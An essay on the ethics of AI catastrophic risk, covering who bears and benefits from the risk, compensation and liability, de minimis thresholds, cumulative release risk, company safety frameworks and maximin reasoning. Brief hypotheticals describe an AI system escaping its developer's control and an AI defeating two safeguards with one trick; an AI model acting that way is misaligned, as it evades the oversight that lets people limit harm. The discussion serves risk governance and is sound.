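Domination depends on who controls a risk, not on its size. A company that could release a dangerous system at will would dominate everyone else even if it never did so, just as a kind master still dominates his slave. Effective public control would end the domination, but the public might then choose to take a large risk, and some people might still get little in return for bearing it.

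### Who gains and who loses from AI

The executives of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, impose the risk, benefit from it and bear it themselves. Their investors usually have less say over particular releases but can also make fortunes. Employees earn salaries and often own shares. They can refuse to work on a system, but they remain at risk even if they quit. Users get useful products without deciding what the company builds next. Non-users may gain from new medicines or cheaper goods, or they may lose their jobs.

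Some people who face a danger may know less about it than others who face it too. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe cleaners in San Francisco who complained in March 2020 that contractors had sent them, without warning, into Amazon offices that people with the coronavirus had used. Amazon had taken care to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. Similarly, an AI company's employees may know about worrying test results that the public has never seen.

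Whether the risk is worth taking also depends heavily on age. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone immediately. A man of 85 with five years left to live would lose about 18 days on average, while a girl of ten with 75 years left would lose nine months. If the system also gave each of them a 10% chance of five extra years, each would gain about six months. Releasing the system would be a good bet for the man and a bad one for the girl. She could also wait twenty years for a safer system, while he couldn't. The gravely ill may have even less to lose than he does, though many old or dying people would refuse the bet for their grandchildren's sake.

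A farmer in Malawi and an investor in California face the same risk of extinction from AI. The farmer might gain more from it in one respect, because medical advice by phone is most valuable where there are few doctors. But she will benefit from that advice only if she can afford it, and she owns no shares in AI companies that would gain value if they succeeded.

If all goes well, future people could receive most of the benefits because so many of them could exist. On an impersonal view, this is a strong reason to develop AI if doing so improves humanity's long-term prospects. Knutsson would give this reason much less weight, because he thinks the happiness of a newly created person may be a pure benefit.

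People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. Cremer and Kemp criticise an influential school of thought that treats a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, even if people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years. This school draws partly on transhumanism, the view that moving beyond the limits of human biology would be valuable. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. An executive who shared these hopes could sincerely believe that superintelligence would benefit everyone, while many of the people she was endangering wouldn't want what it offered.

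### Does it help that developers are in danger too?

If AI kills everyone, it will kill its developers too, so they are more exposed to the risk they create than a factory owner who lives upwind of his own smoke. This shared exposure reduces the moral hazard, and it suggests that developers who go ahead think the risk is acceptable for themselves as well as for other people.

But some moral hazard remains. An executive who considered only his own prospects would count only his own death, when eight billion people might die. He also gets more in return for the risk than almost anyone else. A 1% chance of death may seem worth it to someone who stands to gain a billion dollars and a place in history, but that doesn't make it worth it for a bus driver who gets a better phone. If the catastrophe fell short of extinction, the danger might not be equal either. A rich executive could sit out an engineered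 pandemic in a remote house, but a nurse would have to go to work.

Even if everyone faced equal danger, that wouldn't be enough to make imposing it acceptable. Maheshwari and Nyholm imagine two drunk drivers who endanger each other equally. Each still dominates the other, because each puts the other's life at risk without permission. Sharing a danger makes the person who imposes it less of a hypocrite, but it doesn't give the other people any control over it.

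### What a fair system would require

Hansson's condition is that a risk must belong to a fair system that benefits each person exposed to it. This is demanding for AI because the ten-year-old girl in the example above would have to gain, not just people on average. She would gain if the system gave her a 20% rather than a 10% chance of five extra years, because her expected gain would be a year and her expected loss nine months.

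Money could make up for some of the risk. At the rate in the earlier example of dangerous jobs, each person would need $100,000 to accept a 1% chance of death. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. If AI doubled it and everyone received an equal share of the increase, each person would get about $12,500 a year, or $100,000 over eight years. AI could therefore produce enough wealth to pay people for a substantial risk, but only if it greatly enlarged the economy and governments or companies shared out the gains. A general hope that wealth will spread doesn't meet Hansson's condition, since most of the wealth could go to the companies' owners.

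The risk must also be no greater than necessary. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. A developer would therefore have to show both that everyone would be better off with AI than without it and that more careful development wouldn't bring similar benefits with less danger.

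Finally, the people at risk would need some control over the rules, or they would still be at the developers' mercy. Driving doesn't meet such strict conditions, as a developer might object, since nobody checks that every pedestrian gains from cars. But voters can change the traffic laws, and a pedestrian's risk on any one day is far below 1%.

### Jeb and the falling debris

Some people will lose from a useful activity even if most of its benefits are widely shared. Endörfer considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and gets nothing from air travel. Jeb is one of ten million people in this position, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of being badly hurt by falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be hurt, including Jeb, who loses his left arm.

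Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The people who benefit from air travel could pay that sum to each victim, or pay 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million people at risk. Either scheme would cost about $5 million. Ex ante contractualists have no reason to prefer the first scheme, because beforehand both are worth 50 cents to each person at risk. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, they would have to prefer the second scheme. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that the dollar he received earlier was his compensation.

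An ex ante contractualist could reply that most people dislike gambling and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, which seems an absurd amount to spend to avoid paying out $5 million. But contractualists who refuse to add up small burdens can't object to the total if enough people share the cost.

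Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help Jeb, whatever he received in advance. If the duty is only to take him to hospital, he would be left without a working prosthesis, which is still callous. If the duty is to compensate him for the whole loss, ex post contractualists could permit air travel on the same terms. The ex ante view would then lose its main attraction, which is that it forbids fewer useful activities than the ex post view.

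Endörfer therefore prefers the ex post view. It allows a useful activity that is bound to injure someone, provided that the victims receive enough compensation and that paying it doesn't burden anyone too much. But compensation can't excuse everything. For example, it would be wrong to fire a revolver with five loaded chambers at a stranger's legs, even if the shooter then paid the medical bills.

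No payment can make up for death. Endörfer would still let ambulances speed if this killed one person and saved two, because the losses are comparable and fewer people die. But if debris falling from a plane killed someone, and a ban on flying would harm nobody as seriously, Endörfer would conclude that air travel was wrong without some special justification. He suggests that perhaps airlines shouldn't fly over people's homes, and that builders shouldn't get permits for sites where we can expect a worker to die. Many people will find these limits too strict.

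On Endörfer's view, a company whose medical chatbot was sure to injure some patients would have to compensate them. If it was sure to kill some, the company would have to show that it prevented more deaths or comparable harms. His view gives much less guidance about a 1% chance of extinction, because he treats a harm as foreseeable only if someone is almost certain to suffer it. For less likely harms, he leaves open how much contractualists should discount people's complaints.

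### When the company can't pay

Legal liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to take care. Douglas and colleagues hold that a developer is morally liable only if it deserves blame, which requires that it could have foreseen and prevented the accident. Blame can be hard to establish when a model learns its own rules from data and its developers can't explain its decisions. Strict liability avoids this difficulty by making a company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault.

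Neither kind of liability works properly when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $5 billion, or 0.5% of the expected damage. It would pay nothing if everyone died, because no one would be left to sue.

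One solution is to make companies pay for the risk in advance by requiring them to buy insurance. Insurers would want to inspect the companies and would charge more if they found poor safeguards. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base their prices on, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them too. Governments can make insurance possible by capping the companies' liability and covering the rest themselves, but this leaves the public bearing the worst losses. The United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957, while requiring plant operators to carry insurance.

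Courts could also use punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to charge companies for disasters that could have happened but didn't. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage to a hospital. The court finds that the release also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, so if the court valued each life at $10 million, it would add $1 billion to the award. If only one in five equally dangerous releases led to a lawsuit, the court would have to add $5 billion to give companies the right incentive.

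This would give companies a reason to prevent disasters they could never pay for. But the court would have to estimate a probability that nobody can measure, and companies would have a reason to hide their near misses. It also works only if smaller accidents come before the catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether they would.

At $10 million a life, the charge for a 1% chance of killing everyone would again be $800 trillion, which no company could pay, so it would amount to a ban. The charge for a 1 in 10 million chance would be $8 billion, which a large company could afford. Shared equally, that would give everyone in the world a dollar. Any payment for extinction would have to come in advance, because nobody would be left to ask for more afterward, as Jeb could after he lost his arm. Even with the dollar, people would be as much at the company's mercy as before unless the public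 had some control over the decision.

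## How low must the probability of catastrophe be?

A 1% chance of killing everyone is hard to justify on any of the theories considered so far, but few people would object to a one-in-a-trillion chance. Intuitively, there is a limit somewhere between the two below which a developer may simply go ahead.

Häggström explains why some threshold for acceptable risk seems necessary. Whenever he crosses a street, he might start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo led to the First World War. He thinks the chance of this is greater than 10⁻³⁰. Crossing the street is still permissible, so he wouldn't worry about an AI model that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

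### Risks too small to count

Risk analysts call a risk de minimis if it is so small that people may ignore it. The philosopher Martin Peterson defines the term by probability alone, so a risk whose probability is below a given threshold is negligible however bad the outcome would be. A common threshold is a one in a million chance of death.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a probability threshold below which risks can be ignored. The problem with such a threshold depends on whether people apply it to each risk separately or to many risks together. To see the problem with applying it separately, suppose a machine draws one of ten million numbered balls and kills a prisoner by the method that matches the number. Each method has a 1 in 10 million chance of being used, so someone who ignored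 every risk below 1 in a million would ignore them all, although the prisoner is certain to die.

An AI company could make the same mistake less obviously. It might list a thousand separate routes to extinction, such as different engineered viruses, and find that each has a 1 in 2 million chance of happening. Each route would be below the limit, but together they would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing everyone, which amounts to four million expected deaths.

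Applying the limit to the total risk could fix this, but then nobody could call a risk negligible without knowing about all the others grouped with it. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that ordinary people don't have enough time or information for that. It is also unclear which risks should be grouped together. Most people's total chance of dying this year is far above one in a million, so if all causes of death are grouped together, none of them is small enough to ignore.

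Ignored risks can also add up over many decisions. If a regulator exempts 1,000 chemicals that each give a person a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death, together they give that person about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, expected most exemptions of this kind to be useful or harmless, but warned that the actual threshold could end up far from the official one. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, how multiple risks add up had received too little attention.

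Aven and Seif defend the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in ..." (discussed in Stefánsson and Lundgren, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, 2022). *Why De Minimis?* (2007) argues that a cut-off can be justified, if at all, only because policymakers have limited powers of reasoning, and that fully rational policymakers would have no use for one. This justification is reasonable for a regulator with thousands of chemicals to review, but weak for an AI company deciding whether to release its most powerful system, because the company makes few such decisions and has plenty of staff to study them.

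In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) tries to rescue the principle with the idea of normality that he also applies to rights. He proposes that people may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough. Splitting the prisoner's death into ten million methods then doesn't make it ignorable, because it wouldn't be abnormal for the machine to draw any particular ball. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections, which Smith answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Even if his answers succeed, they don't give a developer a probability to aim for.

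### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The alternative to ignoring small risks is to count them at their expected value. Häggström does this for an AI model with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people. The result is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

He doesn't conclude that releasing the model would be wrong, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large harm can lead to absurd results. In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, since the reward would be infinite. In a modern version, an unarmed mugger demands a woman's wallet and threatens to kill 10²⁰ people by magic if she refuses. If she thinks there is a one in a trillion chance he is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths from refusing is 100 million.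 On that calculation she should hand over the wallet, but hardly anyone thinks she should.

It is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. A 50% chance that ten people die seems worse than the certain death of one person, and a 25% chance that a hundred die seems worse still. Each step halves the probability and multiplies the deaths by ten, so after a hundred steps the probability is about 10⁻³⁰ and the number of deaths is 10¹⁰⁰. Anyone who accepts every step must let one person die for certain rather than run a risk as remote as the one in Häggström's street. Avoiding that conclusion means holding that, at some step, halving the probability matters more than having ten times as many victims. A de minimis threshold is one place to stop, but a slight difference in probability then decides whether an enormous harm counts at all.

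The problem is much less serious if we count only people alive now. AI can kill at most eight billion of them, so a probability of 10⁻³⁰ means practically no expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance isn't absurdly small, since aviation and nuclear regulators routinely use figures that small or smaller.

The difficulty returns if we count future people. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ future people could live on Earth, which raises the expected toll of a one in a million risk from 8,000 to ten billion. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies or for digital minds, turn even a 10⁻³⁰ chance into trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, these estimates would make even crossing a street monstrous. Häggström is sympathetic to longtermism but considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI. He seems right, because the eight billion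 people now alive are enough to make a one in a million risk serious.

### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he isn't "fully on board with the Orthodox AI doom scenario". According to Häggström, Aaronson has a "Faust parameter" of 2%, his term for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. He thinks that much risk is worth taking for the hope that AI could save humanity from the many other things that threaten to wipe it out.

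A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. If survival is all that matters, Aaronson's bargain is worth taking only if AI would lower the other risks of extinction by more than two percentage points. Whether it would depends on how large those risks are and how much AI could reduce them.

People's Faust parameters can differ enormously. Häggström says only that his is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. Bostrom has argued that, on some assumptions, people alive today could gain from taking a risk as high as 97%. But a Faust parameter measures only the risk one person would accept, and AI developers are risking everyone's lives, not only their own.

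Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 82% after ten releases and first falls below 50% after 35, when it is 49.3%. Extinction is then more likely than survival, even if every developer has kept to the 2% limit. To hold the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each release would need a risk below about 0.058%, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

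Jackson and Smith raised this problem about the two skiers. A developer might reply that the risks aren't independent. They might all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a certain training method produces systems that seek power. If so, the releases may all be safe or all be dangerous, and in the extreme case the total risk stays at 2% however many there are. But new systems are usually more capable than old ones, so a danger absent from the first ten could appear in the eleventh. Since nobody knows how closely the risks are linked, a limit has to apply to the total, not just to each release.

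### Limits in other industries

Regulators in other industries have already decided how much risk to allow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

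The table applies the aviation and nuclear figures to an AI system that could kill everyone.

| Limit | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear, "unacceptable" above this | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| US aviation, for a system that runs all year | About 1 in 114,000 | About 70,000 |
| British nuclear, "broadly acceptable" below this | 1 in a million | 8,000 |

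These limits seem much less strict once the whole world is at risk. An airliner with 300 people aboard, flying at the limit of one in a billion per hour, causes 0.0000003 expected deaths per hour. For an AI system to cause no more expected deaths than that, its chance of killing everyone would have to be at most about one in three trillion per year. An ex ante contractualist would instead apply the aviation limit to each person's risk, which allows a probability of catastrophe about 27 million times higher. Anyone who borrows a limit from another industry therefore still has to make a moral choice between keeping individual risk the same and keeping total expected deaths the same.

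When a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This standard would be very demanding for AI. A safeguard that lowered the chance of killing everyone by 0.001 percentage points would prevent 80,000 expected deaths, which at $10 million a life is worth $800 billion. A developer would therefore have to adopt almost any safeguard that worked, but would first have to find out how much each one reduced the risk.

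Engineers estimate very small risks by breaking a disaster down into smaller failures they can study. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in every thousand times they are needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million times. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a landmark 1975 study of nuclear reactors that used this method. Testing alone would be impractical, because showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without one.

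The method works well when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for the most advanced AI systems, which have many uses, operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors. They add that most current models of AI risk treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system trying to get round two safeguards might defeat both with the same trick, in which case multiplying their failure rates would greatly understate the risk.

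Experience alone would not provide the missing evidence soon. Even if all releases were equally risky, a hundred releases without a catastrophe would rule out only a risk above about 3% per release, at the usual 95% confidence level. That 3% is higher than Aaronson's limit for AI development as a whole.

The figures from other industries are still a useful comparison because they show how small a risk regulators have insisted on when the possible disaster was much smaller than extinction. Those industries also require the manufacturer to provide the evidence of safety. An aircraft manufacturer can't excuse an untested design by saying that nobody has proved it dangerous, and Häggström thinks AI developers should likewise have to demonstrate before release that the risk is small.

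### What AI companies have written down

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI companies had begun to adopt capability thresholds but did not seem to have clear risk thresholds. Yet a company accepts some risk with every release, such as what might be a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, even if it never states the figure.

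Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds. A risk threshold can stop a company from waiting until it sees its results to decide what is acceptable. But risk estimates are unreliable, and a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. In the same year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable.

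Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts favoured a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), with ALARP in between (0.90), which is the structure used in the British nuclear industry. They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on deployment (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. They mildly supported basing the limits on those of other industries (0.61), but agreed somewhat more strongly that such limits might not suit AI (0.82). Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate at all, which may have made thresholds seem desirable.

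By December 2025, companies had made little progress on stating how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' safety frameworks, which are their published rules on which dangers trigger which safeguards. The highest score for defining risk tolerance was Meta's 22%, and none of the 12 companies combined a probability of harm with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for AI systems with the wrong goals as exploratory, and it set no explicit criteria for accepting that risk.

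The scores measure what companies had promised in writing, not how carefully they behaved, and the documents change often. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers updated their frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks still differed in how they defined thresholds and how often they required tests. Still, a company that promises to avoid thousands of deaths without giving a probability hasn't said whether it considers a 1% chance of them too high.

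Laws now refer to these frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to have measurable criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They must also estimate and model the risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term and that experts haven't agreed on its meaning. Requiring measurable criteria doesn't by itself produce a risk threshold, because a company can measure what its system can do without estimating how likely it is to kill anyone.

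California's law covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But if the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, the company has no probability limit to violate.

### Compared with what?

Many developers consider how much a risk adds to some baseline, which they call marginal risk, rather than how large the risk is in total. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored both allowed for comparisons with competitors. Anthropic wrote that if another company developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and that it might then lower its own requirements.

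The idea behind this comparison is sensible, because an AI system that repeats information already in every library does little to help a terrorist. Other industries use similar comparisons. European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. But railways have accident records that show how safe their existing systems are, while nobody has shown that existing AI systems are an acceptable standard for new ones.

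*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that AI developers judge a model's risk against different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and its competitors' models. It warns that a shifting baseline can hide a growing danger. Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A company that compares each model only with the previous one will see a small increase each time, but after 20 models the yearly chance will have risen by two percentage points. The company would see the full increase if it compared every model with the world before any of them existed.

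Comparing a company with its competitors is a poor way to judge whether its risk is acceptable, because two companies can each use the other to justify their own risk. If each imposes an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, neither is more dangerous than its rival, yet together they expose everyone to a risk of nearly 2%. A company may use marginal risk to measure the effect of its own decision, but that measure leaves out the rest of the risk the public faces.

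### Who may set the number

Setting a limit requires separate judgements about how likely a catastrophe is and what likelihood is acceptable. AI companies have the best access to their own systems, so they should help estimate the likelihood, but their technical knowledge gives them no special authority to decide what risk other people should accept. Yet Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company a score of zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance.

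Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). One reason may be that they thought companies might play down risks to stay within the limits (1.44).

Respondents were less enthusiastic about input from the general public (0.66) than from research institutions (1.43), and some worried that the public lacked technical knowledge. That lack of knowledge is a good reason not to ask the public to estimate how likely an AI takeover is, but a weak reason not to ask whether they would accept a one in a million chance of being killed by one.

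Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, and they cite US nuclear regulators, who consult the public, as an example. Fischhoff (1994) goes further in *Acceptable Risk*, arguing that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering both the views of everyone who may be exposed to it and the technology's benefits. If he is right about benefits, a single risk threshold can't suit every AI system, because some systems are much more beneficial than others.

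No national regulator represents everyone whom AI may endanger, and the need to limit the total risk makes this problem harder. Suppose the world agreed to accept a one in a million chance of catastrophe per year from AI. If ten companies shared this risk equally, each could impose an annual risk of about 1 in 10 million, and each company's share would shrink if an eleventh appeared. No company can make its rivals accept such a division, and no government can enforce it on companies outside its jurisdiction, so limiting the total risk would require an international agreement.

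## Should the worst outcome decide when it cannot be undone?

A limit on the probability of a catastrophe doesn't account for whether anyone could recover from it. After most disasters, survivors can bury the dead, sue the company responsible and rewrite the rules. Human extinction would leave no survivors, and some philosophers think this is a reason to give the worst outcome more weight than its probability alone would give it.

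Every death is irreversible, but extinction is different because no one is left to act afterwards. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the faulty part and airlines replace it in every similar aircraft, so later passengers are safer.

A developer can learn from an AI system that deletes a customer's files, but one that kills everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake or be compensated for it. Trial and error can prevent such a catastrophe only if smaller accidents come first and are similar enough to suggest a remedy. A catastrophe could also be irreversible without killing everyone, for example if a small group used AI to hold power permanently.

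### How bad would extinction be?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to think the reverse.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, compares the years of life lost in a war that kills 99% of people with those lost in a war that kills everyone. If the Earth stayed habitable for another billion years with a population of 10 billion, peace would allow 10 billion billion years of human life. If 1% of people survived a war and the population recovered within a thousand years, humanity would lose about 8 trillion years of life. If the war killed everyone, the loss would be over a million times greater.

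In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the event of going extinct from the condition of being extinct that follows. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would also be bad.

Torres thinks that if everyone freely chose not to have children, the resulting extinction would not be bad. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism. But the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

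Someone need not add up future happiness to agree with Sidgwick that extinction involves a further loss. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, and extinction would end friendship, music and jokes. Hans Jonas thought humans were the only known beings capable of moral responsibility, so morality would disappear with them. A few philosophers, including David Benatar, think a world without people would be better, but Benatar accepts only voluntary extinction.

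All of these views hold that it would be terrible for an AI system to kill everyone, but they differ enormously on how terrible. If only people now alive count, and each would lose 40 years, the loss is 320 billion years of life. Parfit's way of counting makes it about 30 million times larger. Multiplying a loss that large by a tiny probability raises the same problem as the mugger's threat. Torres offers a more modest reason to think extinction is worse than its death toll alone. People who knew that humanity was ending might feel a despair that survivors of other disasters do not.

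People who agree that extinction would be terrible may mean different things by "extinction". Torres notes that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI system that replaced us. By that definition, humanity could survive even if all eight billion people now alive died.

### The value of waiting

If people can't undo a choice, they have a reason to put it off until they know more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Suppose a company has an AI system that will bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and do harm worth 1,000 if it isn't, and there is a 5% chance that it isn't. The expected value of releasing it now is (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000), or 45. Suppose also that a year's delay would cut the benefits to 90, but tests during that year would show for certain whether the system was safe. The company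 would release it only if it passed, so the expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 90, or 85.5.

Waiting is better here only because the company learns something from the tests. If it learned nothing and released the system anyway, the expected value would fall to 35.5. With these figures and no false alarms, the tests would have to catch more than 19% of unsafe systems to make the delay worthwhile.

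The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, describes official guidance that until 2023 told US agencies they might defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has drawbacks. Sunstein points out that agencies can seldom tell whether a delay is worthwhile, because they lack the information they would be waiting for. AI presents the same difficulty, since nobody knows how much another year of safety research would reveal. Waiting for evidence also doesn't keep a regulator's options open if companies keep releasing new systems in the meantime.

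Delaying AI is the more reversible choice for humanity as a whole, because it could end a delay that turned out to be a mistake but couldn't reverse its own extinction. The delay would still be irreversible for anyone who died of a disease that AI might have cured in the meantime.

### Maximin

The simplest way to let the worst outcome decide is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probability. If releasing an AI system might kill everyone and waiting would not, a developer following maximin must wait, however unlikely the disaster.

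Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with another that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the better scenario is 99% likely.

The economist John Harsanyi illustrated this objection in 1975. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a dull job, so under maximin she should stay in New York. Harsanyi thought anyone who followed the rule consistently could hardly cross a street.

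Harsanyi's example works because everyone knows that plane crashes are rare. When nobody has any idea of the probabilities, he favoured treating the possible outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein calls that assumption arbitrary, because having no reason to think one outcome more likely than another isn't evidence that they are equally likely. With AI, the estimated chance of catastrophe would depend on how someone listed the outcomes. Listing "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, but splitting the good outcome into "modest benefits" and "great benefits" lowers it to one in three.

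Following maximin can also mean rejecting a precaution. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5, while the death of the lake would be a loss of 12. If people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway, they lose 17 instead of 12, so under maximin they should do nothing.

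Under a rival rule, minimax regret, they would choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best they could have done is smallest. Adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5, while doing nothing could fall short by 7, so they would add it. A costly pause in AI development that might fail to prevent a catastrophe has the same structure, so maximin would rule it out.

### When should people ignore the probabilities?

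Harsanyi was criticising John Rawls's use of maximin, but Rawls defended the rule only for special circumstances. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to build a core precautionary principle. It recommends maximin when people have no reliable probabilities, care little for gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and have no other options except ones that could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

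He illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In the first, the player either wins $100 or is shot, and in the second, the player either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the probabilities would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. But Sunstein points out that people sometimes know a probability's range even when they can't give a single figure. Someone confident that the chance of extinction is at least 1% hardly needs maximin to object to that risk. The rule matters most to people who think the chance could be 10% or one in a million and can't say which.

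People could hardly accept extinction, but the safer option must also avoid outcomes that bad. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben argues that humanity might die out because it failed to build AI, and he counts extinction as an infinite loss either way. He concludes that the two infinite losses cancel, so AI's ordinary benefits make building it the better choice.

The infinite losses cancel only because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. If one option carried a 10% chance of infinite loss and another a one in a billion chance, Leben's method would treat them alike, though any sensible person would choose the second. A short delay would also add only a few years of background risk, the chance of catastrophe from other causes.

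The hardest condition for AI to meet is that people must care little about what they would give up. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could absorb the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein disagrees about the climate and says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A cancer patient waiting for a cure cares about those gains. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. On that reading, the patient could badly want a cure and still refuse to risk extinction for it. But people risk their own deaths for small gains whenever they drive, so Aldred would need to explain why extinction is different.

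Much depends on what the developer would do instead. Never building advanced AI could mean giving up enormous benefits. Delaying only the most dangerous systems, while doctors and scientists continued to use existing ones, would sacrifice much less. The condition therefore supports a limited delay more plausibly than a permanent ban.

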